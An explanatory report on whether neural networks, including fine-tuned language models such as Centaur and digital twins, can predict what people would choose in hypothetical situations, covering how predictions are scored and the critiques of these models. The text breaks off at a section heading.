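# Can a neural network reliably model what a person would choose in a hypothetical situation?

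## What is being predicted, and how predictions are scored

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, which training sets so that the function's outputs match a body of examples. When the examples are human decisions, the network is a choice model, which takes a description of a situation, and sometimes of a person, and returns a probability for each option. Psychologists and economists built choice models long before neural networks, mostly as short equations with a few parameters. Newer choice models include language models, networks trained to predict text, which can be asked to answer a question as a particular person would. Researchers want to use them to pilot surveys and policies, and companies sell them as substitutes for market research. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) also mentions proposals for software that would negotiate,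 work or date on a person's behalf.

How reliable such a network is depends on what it predicts and how its predictions are scored. Studies differ on both, so the same network can look very good or very poor.

### Four targets

A nurse might move to another city for a better-paid post. If a hospital there will make her an offer next month, whether she accepts is a future choice. If no offer is coming, but a researcher asks whether she would move for 20% more pay, her reply is an answer to a hypothetical question. This is distinct from what she would really do if the offer arrived, with a house to sell and a contract to sign. This report calls that a hypothetical choice, meaning what a person would choose in a described situation that they are not in. If she turned down a post three years ago, while her father was ill, whether she would have taken it had he been well is a counterfactual choice,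 meaning a choice on a past occasion with something about the occasion changed.

Anyone can check a prediction of the future choice by waiting a month. Checking a predicted answer to the hypothetical question is easier still because it takes only a questionnaire, so most of the evidence on neural networks concerns these answers or answers to attitude questions. To check a prediction of a hypothetical choice, the situation has to become real. Experimenters arrange this for small stakes, with games played for real money, but they cannot do it for choices about jobs, illnesses or wars. For these, they can record predictions for many people, wait until the situation arises for some of them, and assume that the method works as well for the rest.

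No observation can check the counterfactual choice. The nurse made one decision on that day, with her father ill, and a new offer now would test a woman three years older who remembers refusing. An experiment that randomly assigned many nurses to the original or changed circumstances could estimate only the average effect of the change, by comparing the two groups. If half of each group accepted, the change might have affected nobody's decision or reversed everyone's, and the data would be the same. A claim about what one person would have done therefore depends on trust in the model, which has to come from the model's record on predictions that can be checked.

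Success at predicting one kind of response does not guarantee success at predicting another. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) compared simulations of 1,052 American adults with those adults' own responses. Giving the language model interviews and survey answers instead of only demographic facts improved its predictions on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, but not in games with real stakes.

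### One person or a group

A forecast that 60% of nurses would move can be exactly right without showing which nurses would move. The group's figure is the average of the individual probabilities, and very different groups can have the same average. In a group of 100, the average is 60% if 60 nurses are certain to move and 40 are certain to stay, or if each nurse has a 60% chance of moving.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, separate three levels of success. A model may match the average answer to a question, the distribution of answers (how widely they spread around the average and in what shape), or each person's own departure from the average. Their test for the difference is to shuffle all the predictions for a question among the people, which leaves the average and the distribution unchanged but removes any connection between the predictions and particular people.

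Experiments add another group quantity, the treatment effect, which is the difference that an experimental change makes to the average response. Dividing it by the spread of individual responses gives an effect size, usually Cohen's *d*. A model can get this roughly right without capturing how individuals differ. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) tested digital twins, which are language models given a named person's own answers or interview and asked to respond as that person. In a framing experiment, where two groups read the same problem in different words, the effect size was 0.761 among the people and 0.941 among their twins. But people's departures from their group's average had a correlation of only 0.003 with their twins' departures. The twins would have been a fair guide for choosing between two wordings of a leaflet, but useless for predicting which readers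 the wording sways.

### Three ways to build a choice model

The oldest approach trains a network from scratch on human choices. A typical problem offers an even chance of $2 or nothing against a certain $1, and the network receives the prizes and probabilities as numbers. Classic theories of choice assign each option a value through a formula called a utility function. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) describes replacing that formula with a neural network and fitting it to human choices by gradient descent, which makes many small parameter changes that each improve the fit. This method needs data on many choices. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) introduced choices13k, then the largest public collection of human choices between gambles. It also introduced a remedy for scarce data, which is to train the network on artificial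 choices generated by a psychological model. A network of this kind can handle only situations that its inputs can express, so one that takes prizes and probabilities can't take into account that a person's father is sick.

Language models remove that restriction, because a user can put almost any situation into words. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) describes the gamble above in two English sentences, one for each option. Fine-tuning continues training an existing language model on a narrower set of data, here records of situations and what people chose in them. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) describes Centaur (Binz, Akata and colleagues, *Centaur*, 2024) as the language model Llama 3.1 70B, fine-tuned on a collection of psychological experiments called Psych-101. Fine-tuning often leaves the original parameters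 unchanged and trains a small added set. In a model that Park and colleagues fine-tuned, the added set had 117 million parameters, or 0.43% of the total.

The third route requires no training. A researcher writes a description of the person into the prompt, adds the question, and instructs the language model to respond as that person. The description may be a line of demographic facts, or it may be much longer. Peng and colleagues included each person's answers to more than 500 questions, about 128,000 characters of text. Many studies then record only a single answer, which loses the probabilities. If the model's internals are open, a researcher can keep them by reading off the probability that the network assigns to each of the digits labelling the options, as *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) does. With a closed model, a researcher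 can ask the model to state a probability in its reply.

Training from scratch and fine-tuning usually share an objective. They look for the parameters θ that make the observed choices as probable as possible:

L(θ) = Σᵢ log P(cᵢ | sᵢ, xᵢ; θ)

Here sᵢ is the description of situation i, xᵢ is whatever the model receives about the person, cᵢ is the option the person chose, and P is the probability the model gave that option. The sum is the log-likelihood of the data. The logarithm penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A chosen option contributes −0.11 if the model gave it 90%, −0.69 if the model gave it 50%, and −4.6 if the model gave it 1%.

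If xᵢ is empty, so that the network has no information about the person, and a share q of people choose the first option, the sum is largest when the model's probability equals q for everybody. The result is a model of the group, however many choices it was trained on. Prompting uses a language model whose developers maximised the same expression over ordinary text, with the next word in place of the choice. Only testing can show whether such a model predicts a named person's decisions.

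Testing any of the three routes requires held-out data, meaning people, questions or experiments that the training did not include. The difficulty of the test depends on which of these a study held out. Predicting a new person's answer to a question is easier for a model trained on a thousand other people's answers to it than for a model that was not trained on that question.

### Accuracy, error and calibration

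Accuracy is the share of held-out answers that the model predicts correctly. It needs to be compared with the accuracy of methods that use no information about the individual. On the General Social Survey questions that Park and colleagues used, random guessing was 35% accurate, and predicting the sample's most common answer for everyone was 59.3% accurate. A model has to beat this second figure, the common-answer baseline, before its accuracy is evidence that it has any information about individuals.

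One fair objection to this baseline is that it uses other people's answers to the same question, which a prompted language model has not seen. Nobody has those answers for a new question, so a model that could supply the most common one would already be useful. The objection is weak when the claim is about simulating particular people, because the baseline uses no information about the person. Taking the most common answers from the sample itself also gives no large advantage. Park and colleagues instead took them from the public 2022 wave of the survey, for the 132 questions the surveys shared, and still got 56.3%.

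The usual measure for answers on a numerical scale is mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and actual answers. Some studies convert it to an accuracy by dividing it by the range of the scale and subtracting the result from one. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the model predicts 6, the accuracy is 0.833. Accuracies calculated this way look high even when the predictions are poor. In the studies by Peng and colleagues, random answers scored 0.629, a language model with no description of the person scored 0.734, and the full digital twins scored 0.748. The twins' score does not mean that they got about three in four answers right.

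A model is calibrated if, among all the cases where it gives an option a 70% probability, people choose that option 70% of the time. A user who acts only on the confident predictions depends on this property, but a calibrated model may still be unable to tell people apart. If 59% of people choose the first option, a model that predicts 59% for every person is perfectly calibrated. Park and colleagues found almost exactly this pattern in simulations built from demographic facts. They measured skill using the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probabilities and what people chose. A skill of zero means no improvement over always forecasting the sample's own distribution of answers, and one means perfect prediction. The demographic simulations were very well calibrated but had a skill of 0.03. Simulations built from interviews and surveys were also very well calibrated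 and had a skill of 0.28.

### Two correlations with one name

The answers can be arranged in a table with a row for each person and a column for each question. Correlation across people is calculated within a column, and measures how well the predictions for that question rank people in the order of their real answers. Correlation across one person's questions is calculated within a row, and measures whether the model predicts higher answers on the questions where that person gave higher answers. A model can do well within rows with no information about any of the people, because some questions draw high answers from nearly everyone.

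Correlations along the rows and down the columns can differ widely. For the simulations that Park and colleagues built from interviews, the correlation on five personality traits was 0.83 along the rows and 0.56 down the columns. On five economic games it was 0.48 and 0.11. Part of this drop is unrelated to the model, because people's own repeated answers two weeks later also agreed less well down the columns (0.86 for the traits and 0.44 for the games) than along the rows (0.95 and 0.90). But on the games, the simulations' 0.11 is still far below the 0.44 for people's own answers. Peng and colleagues computed their correlation down the columns and got an average of 0.197. They point to this difference in method when they compare their result with the higher one from the interview study.

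Correlation across people also ignores whether predictions are too high or too low overall. In an example from Peng and colleagues, two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over things at 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. A model with only the demographics predicts 3 for both and is one point off each time. A model with more information predicts 3 and 5, which ranks the two people correctly but is still one point off each time. In their real data on this question, fuller descriptions raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907. Conversely, *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) observes that accuracy cannot show whether a model ranks people correctly when all its predictions are near the average.

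Error and correlation can therefore rank two models differently. In the interview study, simulations based on interviews and on surveys reproduced the pattern of a person's traits about equally well (correlations of 0.83 and 0.82), but the interview simulations had a larger error, 0.57 against 0.49 on a five-point scale. They exaggerated the differences between a person's high and low traits, and they misjudged the person's overall level more. Correlation across people is the more useful measure for finding the most extraverted tenth of a population, but error matters to a user who needs the actual scores.

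### People as the yardstick

People sometimes change their answers when asked the same question again later. Test-retest agreement is how often their answers match, and in the study by Park and colleagues it was 79.5% after two weeks.

People can give the same answer twice by chance, so *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) corrects the figure with Cohen's kappa, (A − E) / (1 − E), where A is the observed agreement and E is the agreement expected from the overall popularity of the options. On a question that splits people evenly, E is 50%, and an agreement of 80% gives a kappa of 0.6. If 88% of people choose the same option, E is about 79%, and the same 80% gives a kappa of 0.05, so knowing a person's first answer barely helps predict their second.

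Most studies judge a model against the uncorrected agreement, in two ways. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model scores 73% on a survey, always guessing the most common answer scores 59%, and people give the same answer again 80% of the time.

| Way of reporting | Calculation | Model | Common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | none | 73% | 59% |
| Share of test-retest agreement | score ÷ 80 | 91% | 74% |
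| Share of the distance from baseline to agreement | (score − 59) ÷ (80 − 59) | 67% | 0% |

Both 91% and 67% are correct. A rule that ignores the person altogether would score 74% on the first measure and zero on the second, so readers who see only the 91% might wrongly conclude that the model is nearly as good as the person.

Published results have depended on how predictions are scored. Peng and colleagues cite two early studies of simulated individuals that reported 85% and 88% of test-retest agreement. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed the evaluation behind the second figure, the language model reached 89.0% of people's own consistency, but predicting the average answer for everybody reached 92.6%. The model's score was therefore negative when measured relative to that baseline.

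### Why test-retest agreement is not a ceiling

It is tempting to treat the 80% as the best that any model could do, on the ground that nothing can predict people better than they predict themselves. The arithmetic does not bear this out. Take a question with two options, and a person who picks the first with a fixed probability p each time, independently of any earlier answer. Two of that person's answers agree with probability

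p² + (1 − p)²

whereas a predictor that always names the likelier option is right with probability max(p, 1 − p). For p = 0.9 the agreement is 82% and the best predictor scores 90%. The reason is that test-retest agreement is itself the score of one predictor, the person's earlier answer, and that answer was sometimes the unlikely one.

The best possible score can exceed 80%, depending on why people change their answers. At one extreme, everyone gives their usual answer with the same probability p. Setting p² + (1 − p)² to 0.8 gives p ≈ 0.887, so the best possible score is about 89%. (The common answer can still score 59% in such a population, if roughly 62% of people lean towards one option and 38% towards the other.) At the other extreme, 60% of the answers are completely fixed and the remaining 40% are coin tosses. Agreement is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, and the best predictor also scores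 80%, because it can only guess at the coin tosses. Every other mixture gives a limit between these two. The example model's gain over the common answer is 67% of the possible gain if the limit is 80%, but only 47% if it is 89%. Asking the questions a third time would not distinguish the two extremes, because all three answers would agree 70% of the time in both.

Noise in people's answers also limits correlations. In classical test theory, as *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) explains, the highest correlation that a perfect predictor can reach with a noisy measurement is the square root of the measurement's reliability. Ahn and colleagues report a retest correlation of 0.61 for people's departures from the average answer, so a model that captured everything stable in those departures would correlate with a single round of answers at about 0.78.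 *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) similarly gives two limits for ratings, one for a model as noisy as a typical human rater and another for an ideal model with no noise. Language models are closer to the ideal model only in how little noise they have. The interview simulations of Park and colleagues repeated their own answers 96% of the time, compared with 80% for people.

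All of this assumes that the two answers are independent draws from an unchanging person. Real people violate this assumption in ways that can make the estimated limit too low or too high. Some change their minds between the two dates. Their first answers may still have been perfectly predictable, so the limit could be even higher than 89%. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* therefore treats the human retest figure as a lower bound on reliability. Others remember their first answers and repeat them to be consistent. If people tossed a coin the first time and copied the result the second time, agreement would be 100%, but no model could beat 50%. People also agree with themselves less after two years than after two weeks, so a longer interval lowers the agreement rate that a study divides by and makes the same model look better.

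Once the targets and measures are fixed, there are three main views on whether neural networks can model choice. The first is that choice follows regular patterns, as other natural phenomena do, and that a large enough network with enough data will learn them. The second is that a network can fit the data, but that this doesn't make it a model of the person choosing, which would matter as soon as the situation differs from those in the data. The third is that there is often no definite choice to predict, because people work out what they prefer only when they have to. Supporters of these views disagree about four things: whether a model can tell one person from another, whether its accuracy carries over to new situations, whether answers to hypothetical questions match real choices, and what people do once they learn what a model has predicted for them.

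## The view that human choice can be learned from enough data

Psychologists and economists have written short equations that predict many decisions, but influential papers tested them on only a few dozen problems. On this view, if choice has more structure than the equations contain, a flexible function fitted to enough decisions should find it.

### A gamble worked by hand

Suppose a person can take $45 for certain, or a gamble with a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. The gamble pays $50 on average, so someone who cared only about average winnings would take it. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979, allows for two departures from this rule. People may value a large sum less than in proportion to its size, and they may treat a probability as larger or smaller than it is. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 version has a formula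 for each, which for gains are:

v(x) = x^0.88

w(p) = p^0.61 / (p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61)^(1/0.61)

Here v is the subjective value of x dollars and w is the weight a person gives to a probability p. The $100 prize has a value of 100^0.88 ≈ 57.5, and a probability of 0.5 has a weight of about 0.421. The gamble's value is 0.421 × 57.5 ≈ 24.2, about the same as that of a sure $37. The sure $45 has a value of 45^0.88 ≈ 28.5, so the theory predicts that the person would choose it.

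People facing the same problem don't all choose alike, so a choice model also needs a rule that turns the two values into a probability. A common one is the logistic rule:

P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s × (V_gamble − V_sure)))

The sensitivity, s, sets how strongly a difference in value affects the choice. With s = 0.2 and a difference of −4.3, the model predicts that about 30% of people will take the gamble. If the model applied the same rule to average winnings in dollars instead of subjective values, it would predict 73%.

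Nearly every step here is an assumption that a network could replace with something it learns. The value curve may not be a power function, the weighting curve may have another shape, and prizes and probabilities may not combine by multiplication and addition. The theory also values each option separately, which can produce absurd predictions. For a choice between a sure $45 and a sure $44, the subjective values are 28.5 and 27.9, and the logistic rule predicts that 47% of people would take the smaller sum.

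### Theory as a substitute for data

A network that has to learn all these steps from scratch predicts badly when it has only the amount of data psychologists usually collect. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* used two public competitions in predicting choices between gambles. The first had only 90 problems. Entrants predicted the share of people who would choose each gamble and were scored by mean squared error, the average squared gap between the predicted and actual shares. In the first competition, an ordinary network scored 0.0739, a typical miss of 27 percentage points. A psychological model called BEAST scored 0.0099, a typical miss of 10 points. BEAST adds the results of several kinds of imagined draw to each gamble's expected value. One kind assumes the worst outcome, and another treats all outcomes as equally likely.

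Bourgin and colleagues then combined the theory with the network. They generated about 100,000 new problems, used BEAST to predict what people would choose in each, and trained a network on these predictions until it approximated BEAST. They then trained it further on the real choices, in steps small enough to preserve most of what it had learned. They call this a cognitive model prior because a psychological theory supplies the starting point. The error fell to 0.0053, 24% below the best earlier score, which means the predictions were typically off by about 7 percentage points.

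The same team collected choices13k, a dataset of 242,879 judgments by online workers on 13,006 problems, and used it to test how the advantage of pretraining changes as training data increases. With 1% of the training data, or about 100 problems, the pretrained network had an error of 0.016, against 0.039 for a network that started from random parameters. With all the training data, the errors were 0.00945 and 0.00947 respectively. The theory greatly reduced the amount of data needed, but with the full training set it contributed almost nothing that the network could not learn from the choices alone. Some of the remaining error comes from the data, because only about 16 people answered each problem and the shares the network had to predict are therefore imprecise.

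### Relaxing the assumptions one at a time

A network can predict choices well without showing which of the old assumptions were wrong. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues tried to find out in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021). They analysed 9,831 problems from this data collection, more than 30 times as many as in the largest earlier dataset. They grouped theories into classes, most of which include the simpler classes as special cases, and trained a network to find the best theory in each class.

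The simplest theory, expected value, leaves nothing to learn about prizes or probabilities. In the expected utility class, the network learns the value curve but takes the probabilities as stated. In the prospect theory class, it learns the weighting curve too. In a wider class, the network can combine a gamble's prizes and probabilities in any way, but it still values each gamble separately. In the widest, "context-dependent" class, an unconstrained network receives both gambles together and returns a probability of choosing the first. The table gives the share of problems for which the best theory in each class correctly predicted which gamble most people preferred.

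| Theory | What the network learns | Majority predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | The value curve | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | The value and weighting curves | 82.33% |
| Context-dependent | Any function of both gambles | 84.81% |
| Mixture of theories | Two curves of each kind, and when to use them | 84.15% |

Going from the first row to the third removes less than a fifth of the wrong predictions, so the old theories already captured most of what determines the majority's preference. The learned curves also resembled those theorists had drawn, with each extra dollar adding less value and small probabilities getting too much weight, although the second effect was weaker than usual. When Peterson and colleagues measured error in the predicted shares, the largest improvement came from dropping the assumption that people value each gamble separately, because the value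 of a prize depended on what the other gamble offered.

The ranking of theories changed with the amount of data. Cumulative prospect theory, the most popular modern variant of prospect theory, beat the original on datasets as small as those in earlier research but lost to it on the large one. BEAST also lost its lead as the data grew, and none of 21 other well-known theories outperformed prospect theory. Peterson and colleagues suggest that psychological theories may have stayed simple because there was too little data to support complex ones. This argument is important to the view that choice is learnable because, if it is right, existing theories are limited by small experiments and not by irregularity in choice.

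The last row of the table is the model they finally proposed. It has two value curves, one of which makes losses count for more than gains, and two weighting curves, one of which leaves probabilities as they are. Small networks take both gambles as input and output how to mix the curves. If every outcome of one gamble is better than every outcome of the other, as with $45 and $44, the model uses a single learned probability of choosing the worse one instead of the curves. It predicted choices in new problems about as well as the unconstrained network and needed less data.

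These results are mainly about the share of a group that chooses each option. When Peterson and colleagues adjusted the mixture model to individual participants, its mean squared error on those participants' other decisions was 0.058, compared with 0.063 for the best conventional version of prospect theory. The held-out problems came from the same random generator as the training problems and had the same format, so the test shows that the network can predict choices in new problems similar to those it was trained on.

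### Moral dilemmas

The same approach works outside gambling. The Moral Machine, an online game, collected roughly forty million hypothetical decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare. In *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) used the 12.5 million decisions in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. They compared a small neural network with models that assign a value to each kind of character and add up the values on each side.

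A model that gave every character the same value predicted 57.1% of held-out decisions. Letting the values differ raised this to 73.2%, and adding a reluctance to make the car swerve and a penalty for crossing illegally raised it to 76.3%. The neural network reached 77.4%, but it was more accurate than the best of the simpler models only when trained on more than about 100,000 decisions. Ordinary laboratory experiments collect fewer than that, so the simpler models would have predicted better there.

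The gain of one point in accuracy from 12 million decisions is an average that hides large errors on particular dilemmas. When a pregnant woman was crossing illegally and a cat was crossing legally, 77.9% of players saved the woman. The additive model predicted 41.1%, because its penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally outweighed the difference in value between a woman and a cat. The network predicted 79.7%. Agrawal and colleagues used such cases to find rules that their equations lacked. One was that players favour people over animals even when the people are breaking the law. Adding six such rules raised the simple model's accuracy to 77.1%. Adding them to the network did not improve it when data were plentiful, which suggests that it had already learned them.

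### How Centaur works

Each of these networks handles only one kind of problem. Centaur, the fine-tuned language model from the previous section, is the largest attempt to build a single model for any experiment someone can describe in words. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes it in full.

They first converted 160 psychological experiments into text by hand, creating the dataset Psych-101. It contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants, in tasks that include gambling, memory, learning categories and planning several steps ahead. Each document is one participant's complete session. In a categorization experiment, for instance, it contains the instructions, followed by sentences recording which shape appeared, which key the participant pressed and which key was correct.

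The starting point, Llama 3.1 70B, is an open language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. The small added set that Binz and colleagues trained consists of low-rank adapters, which are pairs of small matrices that modify the output of each layer. If a layer multiplies its input X by a matrix W, the modified layer computes

Y = XW + αXL₁L₂

where training adjusts only L₁ and L₂, and α controls how much they contribute. The saving comes from their shape. A matrix W with 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns has 64 million entries. With the adapter size used for Centaur, L₁ has 8 columns and L₂ has 8 rows, so together they have only 128,000 entries. Across the whole model, the adapters amount to 0.15% of the original parameters.

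Binz and colleagues trained the model with the log-likelihood objective from the previous section. They counted only errors on the participants' responses, not on the instructions or other text, so the adapters changed only to make human choices more probable. One pass through the data took about five days on a single graphics processor. Further passes led to overfitting, meaning that the model began to fit chance patterns in its training data.

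When Centaur predicts a participant's twentieth choice, its input includes the instructions, the first nineteen choices and their results. This input therefore contains some information about the individual, even without a description of them.

### Tests on new people and new tasks

Binz and colleagues trained their model on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. They report the negative log-likelihood per response, where lower is better. The table shows this as a percentage, which is the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model gave to people's actual responses.

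| What was new | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Specialized cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participants | 0.44 (64%) | 0.58 (56%) | 0.56 (57%) |
| The cover story | 0.51 (60%) | 0.63 (53%) | 0.61 (54%) |
| The number of options | 0.42 (66%) | 0.62 (54%) | 0.98 (38%) |
| The domain | 1.65 (19%) | 1.92 (15%) | none |

On new participants, Centaur beat the established models for each kind of task, such as prospect theory for gambles and reinforcement learning models for tasks with repeated rewards, in all but one experiment. Each of these specialized models used one set of parameters for all participants, whereas Centaur could adapt to a person's earlier answers. This difference seems to explain much of Centaur's advantage in at least two experiments. When Centaur had to predict each response without seeing the person's earlier answers in choices13k and in a study of choices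 between sooner and later rewards, it only matched the specialized models.

The other rows test situations that differ from the training data. The new cover story replaced the spaceship in one of Psych-101's planning tasks, a search for treasure, with a magic carpet. The changed structure was a three-option version of a task in which people repeatedly choose between sources of reward and learn from the results. Psych-101 includes versions with two options and with more than three, but none with three. The cognitive model scored little better than an even guess among three options (1.10), but its parameters came from a two-option experiment and had not been refitted. The new domain was logical reasoning, with questions based on an American law school entrance test. Fine-tuning on other tasks still helped, but the fine-tuned model gave people's answers a typical probability of only 19%.

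A model that predicts human choices one step at a time can still drift away from human behaviour when it runs on its own output. To test this, Binz and colleagues had Centaur complete whole experiments, feeding its own choices back to it. In one two-option reward task, it earned 54.12 points on average, close to the 52.78 that people earned, and it explored uncertain options about as much as they did. In the planning task, as with real participants, some simulated participants planned ahead, some repeated choices that had just been rewarded, and others mixed the two.

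Another test checked whether Centaur had learned something particular to people. In an earlier study of four economic games, participants predicted the responses of either other people or an artificial agent whose responses had matching statistics. They predicted people more accurately. Given the same task, Centaur predicted 64% of the human responses but only 35% of the artificial ones. A general-purpose pattern finder should do about equally well on both, so the gap is some evidence that Centaur shares people's expectations of each other and the errors that follow from them.

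Centaur also helps predict response times and brain scans, which its training did not include. People tend to respond more slowly when several answers are plausible. In nearly 4 million recorded responses, a statistical model that used the uncertainty of Centaur's predictions accounted for 87% of the variation in response times, compared with 75% for Llama and 77% for the cognitive models. Centaur's internal activity also predicted brain scans of people doing the planning task better than Llama's did.

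As in the Moral Machine study, the network's accuracy helped researchers find a better equation. In one experiment, people chose between two products using four expert ratings. According to a rule generated by another language model, participants count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. This rule scored 181.7 on a measure of misfit, compared with 72.5 for Centaur. Binz and colleagues examined the choices that only Centaur predicted and found that people sometimes followed a reliable expert against the majority. A weighted average of that strategy and the original rule scored 71.7, so Centaur's extra accuracy in this experiment came from a simple regularity.

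*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) supports the claim about new tasks with a later and larger dataset, Psych-201, which contains 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants. Centaur predicted people better than the model it was built from on tasks that were not part of its training, with an average effect size of 0.28 and a standard error of 0.10. The study also compared ordinary language models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. Before that training, each generation modeled human responses better than the last. The training nearly always made the models worse at this, and the loss grew from an effect size of 0.02 in Qwen2, one of a family of open models, to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, so a more capable assistant is not necessarily a better model of human choice.

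### How large the network has to be

A model much smaller than Centaur, which has tens of billions of parameters, may be enough to predict people's choices in familiar experiments. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) fine-tuned fourteen language models, with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters, on Psych-101. For new participants in familiar experiments, fine-tuning reduced the negative log-likelihood by 0.188 on average, whereas going from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters reduced it by only 0.019. With large enough adapters, a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched their reproduction of Centaur.

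More participants of the same kind would not add much either. Oh and Gobet repeatedly doubled the training data, from a sixteenth of Psych-101 to all of it, and the gain from each doubling shrank from 0.016 to 0.008 for their largest model. They take this as a sign that the models are close to a limit set by the randomness in people's choices, though they acknowledge that the training method could be the limit instead.

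Model size mattered much more on eighteen experiments from outside Psych-101. Eight comparable models had scored within 0.028 of each other on the familiar experiments, but their scores now spanned 0.244, and the largest model in each family did best. Only three of the fourteen fine-tuned models beat a 14-billion-parameter model without fine-tuning. A small model can thus learn how people behave in a known experiment, but predicting their behavior in an unfamiliar one depends on the broader knowledge that large models acquire from text. Hypothetical choices outside the laboratory usually involve situations that are also unfamiliar to the model.

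Oh and Gobet also tested whether the models use the content of an experiment or merely continue patterns in a participant's earlier responses, as some critics suspect. Without the instructions, the models kept 84% of their advantage over guessing. When placeholders such as "a shape" or "some points" replaced the details of what participants saw and were told, the models did worse than guessing. The models evidently depend on those details, but the result does not show how well a model could do with response patterns alone, because these models had trained on full transcripts and the placeholders may have misled them.

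Size may matter even less for a network designed to model human choice. *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (2026) introduces a small model, CORE, that predicted held-out choices better than Centaur in 47 of 62 studies. The paper describes good prediction as necessary but not sufficient for a model of cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) goes further, calling Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition.

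### Different data instead of more

If adding participants helps little, supporters of this view can still look for data from more kinds of situation. Oh and Gobet kept all 160 experiments in every subset of their training data, so they measured the effect of adding people but not of adding kinds of situation. They consider adding situations more promising, because their models' performance had levelled off on familiar experiments but was far from levelling off on new ones.

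Psych-101 also has no record of the same person in different experiments. A model trained on it can learn how a cautious person gambles, but not whether that person is also cautious with strangers. For *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) collected 261,551 decisions from 591 people, who each completed several of twelve tasks. They trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to predict a person's choices in one task from their choices in another.

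The resulting model predicted held-out participants better than Centaur did, including when the evidence about a person came from a different type of task. The gains were small. When the model predicted social decisions, such as how to divide money, from a different type of task, the negative log-likelihood fell from 1.208 for the original language model to 1.160, so the typical probability given to the person's actual choice rose from 30% to 31%. Asano and colleagues found that the improvement depended on giving the model the right person's earlier behaviour, so some of what it learned was about individuals.

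## The view that fitting choices is not modelling the chooser

A score on held-out data measures how well a model predicts people and situations like those it was trained on. Any pattern shared by the training and test data can raise the score, including one that comes from how researchers recruited participants or laid out an experiment. Critics of the networks in the previous section argue that such patterns explain much of the networks' success. If so, a high score is weak evidence that a network can predict what a person would choose in a situation outside the data, where the patterns may not hold.

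### Noise in the online gambles

The participants in choices13k were online workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. A later reanalysis tested whether networks trained on their choices could predict those from the first of the two prediction competitions, and vice versa. In that competition, 446 people had answered 150 problems in university laboratories. A network pretrained on BEAST's predictions and then trained on the laboratory choices was typically off by 7 percentage points on held-out laboratory problems, but by 17 on choices13k (a mean squared error of 0.0277). Networks trained on choices13k had far more data, but they predicted the laboratory choices no better than simpler methods did. If both groups had behaved the same way, training on the larger dataset should have worked well for the laboratory problems too, so the groups probably behaved differently.

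To find out how, the researchers gave the same problems to a network trained on each dataset and looked for features of the gambles that predicted where the two networks disagreed. They disagreed most when one gamble was clearly better than the other. The clearest cases involve stochastic dominance. One gamble dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of winning any given sum or more, and a better chance for some sums. For example, gamble A, which pays $12, $14 or $96 with probabilities of 5%, 5% and 90%, dominates gamble B, which pays $12, $90 or $96 with probabilities of 10%, 5% and 85%.

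| Chance of winning at least | $12 | $14 | $90 | $96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | 100% | 95% | 90% | 90% |
| Gamble B | 100% | 90% | 90% | 85% |

A is never worse than B, though B looks attractive because two of its three prizes are large. Both cautious and adventurous people should take A, so choosing B suggests a mistake or a guess rather than a taste for risk. In the laboratory, between 84% and 100% of people chose the dominating gamble in 95% of such problems. Online, the range was 62% to 97%, and the network trained on those choices had learned to avoid extreme predictions.

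The researchers then tested whether noise alone could explain the difference between laboratory and online choices. They started from the laboratory network's predictions and assumed that some online workers guessed, while the rest chose as the laboratory participants had, but less consistently. They modelled the inconsistency by multiplying the log-odds of each prediction, ln(p / (1 − p)), by a constant below one, which moves p towards 50%. In the best fit, 27.6% of workers guessed and the constant was 0.62. For example, if the laboratory network gives A a 95% chance, the log-odds shrink from 2.94 to 1.84, which lowers the probability to 86%, and including the guessers lowers the predicted share to 76%. Adding just these two parameters reduced the error on choices13k from 0.0269 to 0.0149, which closed more than half of the gap to the networks trained on that dataset.

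A good fit does not prove that a quarter of the workers guessed, and much of the gap remains unexplained. The laboratory is not a perfect standard either, since people there also fail to follow instructions. But some of what the networks learned from 13,000 problems seems to describe how carefully one group of paid workers answered. For example, the mixture model of Peterson and colleagues includes a probability of choosing dominated gambles, and a value fitted to the online workers would be too high for the laboratory participants.

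### Centaur without its instructions

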